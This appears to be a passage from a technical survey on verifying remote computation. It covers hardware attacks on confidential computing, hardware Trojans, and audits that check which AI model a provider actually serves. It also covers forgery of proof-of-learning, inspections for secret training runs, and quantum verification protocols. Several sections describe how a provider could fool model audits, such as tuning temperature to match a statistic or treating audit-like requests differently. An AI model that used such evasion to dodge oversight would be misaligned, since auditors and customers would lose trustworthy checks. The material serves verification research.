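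In the bank example, the program writes (100, time 1), then reads it and writes (40, time 2). If the memory ignores the second write, the next read returns (100, time 1) again. That entry is in the read fingerprint twice but in the written one only once, so the two will almost certainly differ. The extra work per access doesn't grow with the memory's size. But a program may have paid out money or revealed a secret long before the final check, which makes the offline method unsuitable for a server that runs for months.

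The first version of SGX checked every access with a tree, but it reserved only 128 MB of memory, and the tree and other records used about a quarter of that. The server version, which arrived in 2021, can protect hundreds of gigabytes. At that size, Intel dropped the tree and no longer guaranteed freshness. TDX and SEV-SNP don't have a tree either. Checking adds relatively less delay to disk access because disks are already slow, and *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (2026) presents a file system that guarantees freshness for stored files.

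### DDRop

In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and a memory module and stops selected writes from being stored. The processor later reads the old data, which decrypts correctly, and treats it as current. The parts cost $159. An attacker must control the server's software and needs one brief visit to install the board.

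The attack affects TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues forged an attestation by starting their own virtual machine and getting the processor to sign a valid report containing the measurement of a different, trusted program. A customer who followed all five steps above would have sent their data to the attackers.

The forgery also works in TDX's optional mode, which has stronger protection against altered memory. In the default mode, the researchers could also read another customer's protected memory without leaving any sign. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading its data.

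Some attacks on freshness need only software, not physical access to the machine. *CacheWarp* describes one that returned parts of a virtual machine's memory on SEV-SNP to an earlier state.

### Mior

The attack in *Mior* (2026) also runs entirely in software, but the attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), and the machine must contain a device such as a graphics card. Researchers at ETH Zurich used it to break three guarantees of SEV-SNP: that the provider can't read a protected virtual machine's memory, that it can't change that memory, and that an attestation describes the program that is actually running.

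The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that reading and changing memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. The team tested one recent AMD processor and thinks the two previous generations may also be vulnerable. Some of the same researchers had already broken SEV-SNP twice by interfering with its startup.

AMD treated Mior as a flaw to fix. It lists new security firmware dated August 12 and, as of November, planned to send server makers another update in December. It is also fixing Skyfall, another team's attack, which lets a malicious hypervisor read secrets from a protected virtual machine.

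Once a fix is available, customers can protect themselves by rejecting reports that list an older firmware version. The weakness behind DDRop is harder to fix, because new firmware might block particular uses of stale data but can't add a hash tree to hardware that was built without one.

### Diverted connections

A customer can verify a genuine attestation and still send data to the wrong machine. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual method of encrypting internet connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises their finding that an attacker can silently redirect a connection so that the customer verifies a legitimate server but encrypts the data for a compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection,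 as in step 5, and none prevented this.

The weakness affects working services, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. SC Media traces it to the protocol's focus on which software is running rather than where the server is. The group writing an internet standard for attested connections now includes formal verification in its work. That should help with flaws in the protocol, but the customer must still trust the chip's manufacturer.

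### Does physical access belong in the threat model?

A *threat model* lists the attackers a design is supposed to withstand. Intel's and AMD's threat models exclude people who can tamper with the hardware. DDRop exploits this exclusion, as earlier attacks did. The table compares DDRop with three attacks from 2025. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Equipment | Memory | Guarantee broken |
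|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | about $50 | DDR4 | secrecy and integrity of memory |
| WireTap | about $1,000 | DDR4 | secrecy of memory, including SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | DDR5 | secrecy of memory, including attestation keys |
| DDRop | $159 | DDR5 | freshness and, on TDX, attestation |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit another weakness of low-overhead memory encryption, which always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Wilke's doctoral thesis shows that an attacker can therefore learn something about the data by watching the ciphertext for changes. Varying the encryption with every write would require a counter for each block, and those counters would also have to be protected against replacement with old values.

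TEE.fail also affects GPUs. SecurityWeek reports that attackers could use the stolen attestation keys to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on the protected virtual machine on the main processor.

After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) stated that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy and no protection against altered or replayed data if the attacker has physical access, and that it had published this in 2021. AMD likewise announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would not release any mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. However, AMD has offered updates against at least one other physical attack that it also considers out of scope, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

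Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable if the customer trusts the provider but worries about hackers who break into its software. Data centres have locks and guards, and protecting every memory access would slow down every customer's programs.

Assuming that nobody will physically tamper with the hardware makes much less sense if the customer distrusts the provider, which owns the building and employs the technicians. Confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the provider too. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and governments that compel a provider to give them access.

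The attacker may not have to enter the customer's data centre. Someone who extracts an attestation key from their own server can use it to sign a report for any program. DDRop's forged reports also come from a virtual machine that the attacker controls, which can run on a server the attacker bought. A customer who accepts a report from any genuine chip therefore depends on the physical security of every such chip. This is a serious problem for blockchains that let anyone join with their own SGX machine. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* notes that stolen keys could expose confidential transactions or bring an attacker undeserved rewards.

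Customers can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from particular machines. Intel suggests that owners identify the certificates of the servers they control, so customers can judge how well those servers are guarded. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes providing evidence of which data centre a confidential virtual machine runs in. Both approaches help against outsiders, but the customer still has to trust the provider's staff.

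Manufacturers can also make tampering harder. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building tamper resistance into the silicon of some chips. Tamper-resistant silicon would not by itself stop DDRop, which interferes with the wires between the processor and the memory.

### Chips that are malicious from the start

Attestation also fails if someone tampered with the chip before it left the factory. Few chip designers own a factory, so most send their designs to another company for manufacture. Somebody at that company, or at an earlier supplier, could insert a hardware Trojan.

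A Trojan can be tiny. In *Designing and Implementing Malicious Hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues let an attacker log in without a valid password by adding about 1,300 logic gates to a processor with 1.8 million. In *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues manufactured a processor with a working Trojan about the size of a single gate.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to expose a Trojan that activates only on a rare signal. If that signal is a single 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers per second will need nearly 300 years on average to find it.

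Inspecting the chip under a microscope works better. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared images of four chips with design files in which they had made 40 small changes. Their software found 37 of the changes. The three it missed were all on the newest chip, which had the smallest parts. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit elements. The inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample and must hope that the other chips are the same. It also requires the design files, which the biologist renting a server doesn't have.

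### A slow chip that checks a fast one

A government or company that distrusts modern factories could use an older one under its own control, but the chips would be far slower. In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues proposed combining chips from both kinds of factory. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one task.) The fast chip from the untrusted factory runs the program and produces a proof that the output is correct, which the slow chip from the trusted factory checks.

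The Zebra design uses a version of the GKR protocol. GKR is sound against any worker, so the slow chip will almost certainly reject a wrong answer, even if no inspection would have found the Trojan that caused it.

Zebra has to pass a stricter test than most proof systems because the owner pays for both chips. Together, the chips must outperform the slow chip running the program by itself.

Wahby and colleagues designed both chips in detail and estimated their speed and energy use, but did not manufacture them. They assumed that the trusted factory used technology from the mid-1990s and the untrusted one used the most advanced technology then expected. They tested a relative of the Fourier transform and multiplication on an elliptic curve, both used in cryptography. For large enough computations, the two chips together matched or beat a single slow chip from the trusted factory.

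The gain depends on the untrusted factory being much more advanced than the trusted one, because producing the proof takes far more work than running the program. If the trusted factory were nearly as advanced, running everything on the trusted chip would be more efficient. Zebra is also limited, as GKR usually is, to shallow, regular circuits with exact arithmetic.

Zebra's accounts also left out the work of preparing data about the circuit's wiring, which a trusted computer has to do before each run. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) describes a second design, Giraffe, that includes this work. Giraffe is meant for programs that repeat the same calculation on different data, so one preparation can serve all the copies in a run. It saves resources once there are several tens of copies, and it can handle computations 500 times larger than earlier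 designs. It can also send only the suitable parts of a program to the fast chip and leave the rest to the slow one.

Both designs protect only the correctness of the answer. A Trojan in the fast chip could still stop the chip from working or leak the data it processes. A Trojan in the slow chip could make it accept any answer, so users must still trust the older factory and the software used to design the chip.

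## How can outsiders tell which AI model a remote server ran?

Most customers of AI services receive only text from the server, with no attestation or cryptographic proof of which model produced it. A reply from a cheaper model can look as fluent as one from the model they paid for. A provider saves money by switching to a smaller model or storing the weights in fewer bits than it advertises. It can also run the wrong model or configuration by accident.

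Many vendors sell access to Kimi K2, a language model from Moonshot AI, because its weights are public. Moonshot compared these vendors with its own service on tool calls, the structured commands a model writes to operate other software. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors' results were only 61 to 72 percent similar to Moonshot's. In later tests, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot found that such differences were widespread.

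Many of the differences were unintentional. Moonshot traced a large share of the early complaints to wrong settings for how the model chooses words. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using newer versions of Kimi K2's chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a conversation, to avoid faulty tool calls. Moonshot now publishes a set of tests for vendors, which takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs each. It includes long mathematics problems because short tests can miss damage from quantization.

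Even a model's own developer may not notice when its servers run the model incorrectly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made some of its Claude models' replies worse in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong kind of server, affecting 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Another put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The third, in a compiler, sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

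### Why repeating the request isn't enough

If the weights are public, a customer can run the same model on a trusted machine and compare the replies. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how much randomness is involved. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token it scores highest, so two runs of the same model on the same prompt should match.

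In practice, a model often gives different replies to identical requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", sent 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different replies. All the replies began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

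The outputs differed because the number of other requests on the server varied. A server processes several customers' requests in a batch, and its software splits up long sums differently for batches of different sizes. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The number and type of GPUs also affect the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

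Once one token differs between two runs of the same request, the rest of the reply usually differs too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests alone and then again on a busy server. The two replies often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens in the same positions. A test that only counts matching tokens would therefore make many honest providers look dishonest.

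### Restoring exact comparison

One solution is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for a later version. That version also lets the customer set the random numbers, which makes replies repeatable at temperatures above zero.

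One request for a repeatable reply can slow down every other request in its batch. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server with eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required a repeatable reply, the server had to run the whole batch on the slower software, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size before releasing them. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last one that matched. For more than half of the requests, it never had to go back. Requests that don't need repeatable replies skip the recomputation.

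These methods give identical results only on the same kind of GPU with the same software. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in which two Nvidia GPUs disagree about a sum of four products:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001.

The exact answer is 0.002. The A100 returns this value, but the L40S returns 0 because it loses the small products when adding them to the large ones.

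Hawkeye reproduces such rounding on an ordinary processor. It finds the order in which a GPU adds numbers by including a group of huge numbers that cancel to zero in the GPU's input. If replacing that group with zeros would give the same final result, the GPU must have added the group together before combining it with anything else. Repeating this test for every possible group reveals the whole order. Other tests reveal how the GPU rounds and how many digits it keeps.

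Hawkeye's simulation matched three generations of Nvidia GPUs bit for bit, including on 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The provider doesn't have to slow down its software, but it must say which GPU it used. Hawkeye covers only the arithmetic inside the GPU's matrix circuits. To repeat a whole reply, an auditor also needs to know how the provider's software divided up the work, including any effect of the batch size.

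### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues instead accept that honest runs will differ slightly and measure by how much. Their method, Token-DiFR, removes nearly all the randomness that doesn't come from rounding. It uses a *seed*, a number from which a program generates a repeatable series of random-looking numbers.

1. The customer sends a seed with the request.
2. At each position in the reply, the model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The server uses the seed to draw a random number gᵢ for each token and picks the token with the largest value of ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ, where T is the temperature. The numbers gᵢ come from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the model picks each token with the intended probability.
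3. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model on the request and the finished reply together, and adds the same random numbers to its own scores.
4. If the server's token also has the checker's largest total, the difference is zero. Otherwise, it is the gap between the checker's largest total and its total for the server's token, up to a fixed maximum.
5. The checker averages the differences over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold based on honest runs.

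Suppose the checker's scores for three tokens are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2, the random numbers are 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and −0.1, so the server should have picked the second token. If it picked the first, the difference is 0.3, which rounding might occasionally explain. If it picked the third, the difference is 2.5, which is much more suspicious.

Because the checker follows the server's own text, one mismatched token doesn't spoil the comparison of later ones. The checker can also process all the tokens of a finished text at once, which makes it three to five times faster than the server, according to Karvonen and colleagues. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such a check takes only 1 percent of the original run's computation, but its formula counts only the request, and the checker has to process the reply as well.

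In honest runs, over 98 percent of tokens match exactly. The table shows how well the test separated honest from altered runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of three models, when the honest runs came from a mix of GPU setups. Each number is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered batch looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

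| Change to the server | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored attention data in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

A provider would object to a test with many false alarms. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent, the AUC for detecting 4-bit weights from 300 tokens fell from 0.999 to 0.977. It was still perfect with 1,000 tokens. At that false-alarm rate, the test couldn't detect the temperature change at all unless the checker and the server used the same hardware and software.

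Rare faults are also hard to find by averaging. The researchers simulated a bug that chose 1 percent of tokens at random from the model's two most likely options. Averaging did not detect the bug on this model, but a version of the test that counted only the very largest differences detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

The checker also has to decide which runs to treat as honest. Even with no deliberate fault, one widely used program for running models differed from the reference about as much as a server that stored its attention data in 8 bits. The researchers left that program out of the honest group. A customer who counted it as honest would need a looser threshold and would miss more real changes.

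At temperature zero, the test needs no seed, so customers can use it on existing services. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five vendors of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three vendors' replies differed more, but at least two of them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A vendor could cheat by running the right model only when a request asks for temperature zero.

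### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A token gives little evidence of which model ran if both models would have chosen it. The numbers a model computes while producing the token contain much more information, so in several methods the server sends some of them with its reply. Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies a long list of these numbers by a random matrix to get a short *fingerprint*, which the checker compares with one it computes itself. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999.

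A matching fingerprint shows that the text is consistent with a run of the model, but not that the model wrote it. The provider could write any text, run the advertised model over it once and send matching fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this leaves little reason to cheat, because the provider must still run the advertised model. But they also estimate that a model processes a finished text three to five times as fast as it writes one, so a provider could save money by writing with a smaller model and making the fingerprints with the advertised one. Checking the tokens with a shared seed as well would expose this.

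### Tests that need only the replies

Many services don't let customers choose the seed or see any internal numbers. Customers of these services can only test whether the replies look like the advertised model's. That test is harder because honest vendors use different temperatures and other settings, often without publishing them.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish changes in these settings from a change of model. The auditor uses the public weights to score each reply by how unlikely it is under the advertised model. A different temperature raises or lowers all the scores somewhat, so the auditor finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch and corrects for it. If the vendor has sent some requests to another model, a few replies will still have unusually high scores. The auditor counts the replies that score more than three standard deviations too high and compares the count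 with those from 16 to 19 honest configurations.

The audit wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest vendor services at most 6.9 percent of the time. When 10 percent of replies came from another model, an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the audit never detected it. Two earlier tests, adapted to allow for the same range of honest settings, failed to detect 10 percent substitution. The audit requires less than 16 cents in fees and a few minutes of GPU time.

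*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by asking about facts at the edge of its knowledge, where each model has its own repeatable pattern of right and wrong answers. The auditor doesn't need the weights but must first be able to question a trusted copy. The method detected all 155 substitutions tested, and in the field, 7 of 28 services gave answers inconsistent with the models they claimed to offer. It suits customers of resellers, who can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, but it can't show that the developer's service runs the model the developer claims.

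A quantized copy of a model is harder to detect than a different model because its weights are nearly the same as the original's. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that about 72 queries could expose a server that used a 4-bit version for a tenth of its requests, but only if the queries allowed a wide variety of answers. When the answers were more predictable, the difference was too close to the false-alarm rate to be a reliable signal.

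A provider that knows which statistic the auditor uses can try to match it. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its replies were as surprising on average as the original's. A test based on that average then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the change. A provider can also treat requests that look like an audit differently, so auditors need ordinary-looking questions that they can keep replacing.

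### Proving a statistic for random requests

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check models with secret weights that takes less computation than fully proving every reply. The provider gives proofs for only a few randomly chosen requests, and each proof shows how far the run was from the reference instead of proving every rounding step.

The provider first publishes a hash of its full-precision model. While answering each request, it records the scores behind every choice the model makes and sends the customer a commitment to them. This takes at most about a kilobyte per token. An auditor sends requests like any other customer and reveals itself only after a reply arrives. The provider must then run the full-precision model, making the same choices as in the original run, and prove how far the recorded scores were from the correct ones.

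For each choice, the method converts both sets of scores into probabilities and measures the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any group of tokens. With Llama 3 70B, the distance was above 0.1 for 0.017 percent of choices in honest 16-bit runs, 1.7 percent in 8-bit runs and 11 percent when a smaller model replaced the original.

A single request gives only weak evidence of quantization. With a threshold strict enough to make false alarms very rare, the test flagged between 1.3 and 10.3 percent of 8-bit replies, depending on the model and the questions. It flagged at least 42 percent of replies from a smaller model. If a provider quantizes one reply in ten, the test will flag at least about one audited request in 1,000. Guo and colleagues propose auditing 3,000 requests a day and rejecting a provider if the test flags four or more of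 them. At that rate, this provider has about a 35 percent chance of being caught on any given day and about a two in a million chance of escaping for 30 days.

The researchers saw no false alarms in thousands of honest replies, so they estimated the false-alarm rate by fitting a statistical model of rare events, and concluded that it was below one in 100,000 per request. The method assumes that the provider cheats on at least a tenth of requests and can't recognise the auditor. The published hash ties the provider to one model, but customers can't tell from it whether that is the model whose test results they read about.

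Recording the scores slowed the servers by no more than 1 percent. Guo and colleagues say their method doesn't rely on trusted hardware, but their prototype makes its "proofs" inside Intel's TDX, which takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original request. The prototype therefore has the same weakness that let DDRop's designers forge TDX attestations. A cryptographic proof would avoid that weakness.

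A provider can hide a model's reasoning as well as its weights. Some models write long hidden reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for every token of it. The provider could overstate the number of tokens, and the customer couldn't tell from the reply. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would detect this as a kind of model substitution, but they didn't test it.

### Checking how a model was trained

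Even if a server runs the right weights, a customer or regulator may want to know how the developer produced them. In 2021 Hengrui Jia, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced *proof-of-learning*. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training, along with the data and settings used in each interval. A checker picks some intervals, repeats their training steps and tests whether the result is close to the next saved weights, allowing for rounding differences.

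This tolerance makes forgery possible. Suppose somebody steals a finished model whose weights are at distance 100 from a random starting point, and the checker tolerates a distance of 0.01. The thief can draw a straight line between the two sets of weights and save just over 10,000 evenly spaced points along it. If the claimed training steps barely change the weights, rerunning them from any saved point ends close to that point, which is within the tolerance of the next one. Every interval therefore passes the check, even though the thief did no training.

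A checker could reject such tiny steps, but other forgeries are subtler. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues started from a finished model, invented earlier versions of it and then adjusted the training data until each version appeared to lead to the next. This took less computation than honest training. In 2023 a group that included several of proof-of-learning's inventors published forgeries that needed even less computation and worked against more versions of the check. They concluded that designing a provably secure version would require a better theory of how neural networks learn.

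Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed *proof of training data* in the same year. The developer must commit to the training data and to a random seed that determines the starting weights, which makes it hard to work backwards from a finished model. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, so the checker also looks for this improvement on the data the developer claims to have used. In their experiments, these checks caught all the then-known attacks on proof-of-learning. A small amount of secret extra data is harder to detect because it may change the weights by less than the tolerance.

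If an auditor could repeat training exactly, no tolerance would be needed, and a developer couldn't pass off invented weights as the result of any step the auditor repeated. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh had the developer train in a more precise format, round the intermediate results and record the direction of rounding in close cases. An auditor with a different type of GPU can then round the same way and get identical weights. *Hawkeye*, which two of them co-wrote, notes that these records take up a lot of storage, and its simulated GPU arithmetic is meant to avoid them. LMSYS reports that two reinforcement learning runs on an 8-billion-parameter model had identical training curves, using fixed settings and the same kind of hardware.

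### Did anything else run?

Suppose a government agrees not to train models above a certain size and declares what it says is all the work in its data centres. Every proof about the declared jobs could be valid while other machines secretly trained a forbidden model. The proofs would be the same with or without the secret training, so they can't show that the declared jobs were the only ones. To show that, inspectors have to account for all the hardware and establish that the declared jobs kept it busy.

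Outsiders would start with an inventory of chips. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a hash of the model weights in their memory. Inspectors would check randomly chosen chips, and the owner would have to show which declared training run had produced each hash. If a secret run used 5 percent of the chips and left hashes on all of them, inspectors who checked 60 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip from that run. This doesn't help with chips that are missing from the inventory, so the proposal also requires tracking chips from the factory.

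Electricity use can reveal activity on chips that should be idle. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so a thousand of them at full load would add 0.7 megawatts to a data centre's consumption. But the total doesn't show what a busy chip is computing, and an owner could replace a declared job with a secret one that uses the same power.

Network measurements help distinguish training a model from answering customers' requests. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes up a few kilobytes. But in ordinary large-scale training, groups of machines repeatedly combine their gradients, and the gradient of a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. Sending that gradient once over a link limited to one gigabyte per second would take more than three minutes. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed that chips should exchange data at high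 speed only with a fixed group of others, so that owners couldn't combine many small groups into a large training cluster. Training methods that exchange data less often would make this limit less effective.

Inspectors could also record hashes of the data entering and leaving a group of machines, then choose some of the declared jobs at random and repeat them on a computer they trust. If the results differ, the declaration was false. Repeating a job also shows how long it should take. If the owner declared ten hours and the job needs only six on the same hardware, the machines could have spent the other four hours on something else. Small differences in time would be harder to interpret, since correctly declared jobs also spend time waiting for data.

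Another way to leave no room for a secret program is to fill the device's memory with random data. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik showed how to do this on small embedded devices. The checker sends enough data to fill the memory, and the device must prove that it has stored all of it. If the device keeps a hidden program, some of the data won't fit. This works only if the device can't store data elsewhere or get help from another machine, which is much harder to ensure in a data centre, where servers are connected.

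Researchers have separately tested several parts of a verification system, including repeatable training and the detection of altered models, mostly with models far smaller than the largest ones. There is much less evidence for the complete system that an international agreement would need. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed six approaches based on security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. They found that most of the technologies still had to be built or tested against determined attempts to defeat them.

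## How can an ordinary computer check a quantum one?

An auditor who doubts an ordinary server's result can, as a last resort, rerun the computation on a trusted machine. If the server is a large quantum computer, there may be no trusted machine that can do this.

A *qubit*, the quantum version of a bit, can be in a *superposition* α₀|0⟩ + α₁|1⟩, where α₀ and α₁ are its *amplitudes*. *Measurement* gives 0 with probability |α₀|² and 1 with probability |α₁|². It also destroys the original amplitudes, leaving the qubit in the state that matches the result.

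A machine with 56 qubits has 2^56 amplitudes. An ordinary computer that stored each one in 8 bytes would need 576 petabytes, yet measuring all the qubits gives only 56 bits. The quantum machine can't write a transcript or hash its memory halfway through a run, because it would have to measure qubits it still needs. Refereed delegation and proofs that encode a transcript therefore don't carry over directly.

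Some quantum results are easy to check. Shor's algorithm finds the factors of a large number, and the checker only has to multiply them. Other tasks have no known short certificate, such as simulating a complicated material or *sampling*, which means drawing outputs at random with the probabilities that a quantum circuit gives them. According to *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026), the only known way to check samples from random circuits takes an ordinary computer exponential time.

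### Hiding tests among the real runs

A customer with a small device that prepares single qubits can have a worker run a program without revealing the program. In *universal blind quantum computing*, proposed in 2009, the worker links the customer's qubits into a fixed pattern and measures them one by one. The customer specifies the measurement angles, which determine the program.

The customer hides the angles by first rotating each qubit by a secret multiple of 45 degrees. If the program needs a measurement at 45 degrees and the secret rotation is 270, the customer asks for 315. All eight possible instructions are equally likely whatever the program is, so the worker learns nothing about the program from them. The customer also adds 180 degrees to some instructions at random, which flips those results, and later flips them back. The worker can't discover the secret rotation because one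 measurement gives only one bit and nobody can copy an unknown qubit.

Blindness lets the customer hide tests in the computation. The operation that links two qubits does nothing if either of them is |0⟩. *Noise Inference by Recycling Test Rounds in Verification Protocols* (2026) describes how to use this to build a *trap*, a qubit whose neighbours are all |0⟩. The linking operations leave the trap as the customer prepared it, so the customer knows what result a correct measurement will give.

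*Where to Hide the Traps* (2026) analyses a version in which the customer hides one real run among test runs and rejects the result if any trap gives the wrong answer. With 99 tests, a worker that corrupts a single run has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the real one. Corrupting more runs makes it more likely to hit a trap. Each trap detects only errors that affect it, so the customer has to move the traps until they have covered every position.

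A noisy but honest machine will also set off traps, so this strict rule would reject it. More tolerant versions allow some failed tests, repeat the real run several times and take the majority answer, which works for yes-or-no questions.

The guarantee holds against a worker with unlimited computing power, but the customer must now also trust their own quantum device. If the device sometimes emits two identical photons instead of one, the worker can measure the extra photon to learn about the secret angle.

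Experiments have been tiny. The review *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) describes one from 2013 with four entangled photons, any of which could serve as a trap. In a later experiment, reported in *Verifiable blind quantum computing with trapped ions and single photons* (2023), the server had two ions, one for memory and one to exchange photons with the customer. The review notes that this experiment's two-qubit operation needs to be more accurate before the method can verify results. In simulations for *Hardware requirements for trapped-ion based verifiable blind quantum computing* (2024), the combined imperfections of existing ion traps ruled out secure blind computing over 50 km.

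### Two machines that can't communicate

A customer with no quantum device can check a quantum computation by using two quantum computers that share entangled qubits but can't communicate with each other. The basic test is the CHSH game. The customer sends a random bit x to one machine and a random bit y to the other, and they reply with bits a and b. The machines win if a and b are equal, except when x and y are both 1, in which case a and b must differ.

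Two classical machines can win at most 75 percent of the time. Suppose they fix their answers in advance as a₀ or a₁ and b₀ or b₁, depending on the question. To win every time, they would need

- a₀ + b₀, a₀ + b₁ and a₁ + b₀ to be even;
- a₁ + b₁ to be odd.

Adding all four sums counts each answer twice, so the total must be even, but these conditions make it odd. At least one of the four question pairs must therefore fail, so machines without entanglement can win at most 75 percent of the time on average, while machines that measure entangled qubits can win about 85.4 percent. Over 10,000 games, that is about 8,540 wins instead of 7,500, a difference far too large to be luck.

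A score close to the quantum maximum shows that the machines are quantum, and it almost completely determines which entangled state they share and which measurements they make. This is called *self-testing*. The checker can mix such games with steps of the real computation so that the machines can't distinguish between them.

The weak point is the ban on communication, because two classical machines can win every game if one can pass its question to the other. The checker could place them 300 km apart and demand answers within a millisecond, the time light takes to cover that distance, but this is hard to enforce on somebody else's hardware.

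The first such protocols were also impractical. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (Holler and Natarajan, 2026) puts the total resources for an early one at g^8192 or more for a circuit with g gates. For ten gates, that is a 1 followed by 8,192 zeros. A later protocol needs only about g log g.

### Mahadev's protocol

In 2004 Daniel Gottesman asked whether a purely classical checker could verify a single quantum computer. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) showed that it can, if there is a problem that the quantum computer can't solve.

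The protocol starts by translating the claim into constraints on a quantum state, much as one can translate an ordinary computation into a satisfiability problem. If the claim is true, some state nearly satisfies the constraints, but if it is false, every state violates them noticeably. A checker can estimate the violation using only two kinds of measurement on each qubit. The *standard* measurement gives 0 or 1 as described above. The *Hadamard* measurement is sensitive to the signs of the amplitudes and gives 0 for an equal superposition with a plus sign and 1 for one with a minus sign.

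A classical checker can't make these measurements itself, so Mahadev's protocol forces the worker to make them honestly. The worker must commit to its state before it learns what the checker will request.

1. For each qubit, the checker secretly chooses a measurement and sends a pair of functions. If it wants a Hadamard measurement, both functions have the same set of outputs, so every output y comes from an input x₀ of the first function and an input x₁ of the second. If it wants a standard measurement, the two functions have no outputs in common. The worker can't tell which kind of pair it has received.
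2. The worker applies the first function where its qubit is 0 and the second where it is 1, using a superposition of all inputs. It measures the output and sends the result, y, as its commitment. With the first kind of pair, it now holds α₀|0⟩|x₀⟩ + α₁|1⟩|x₁⟩.
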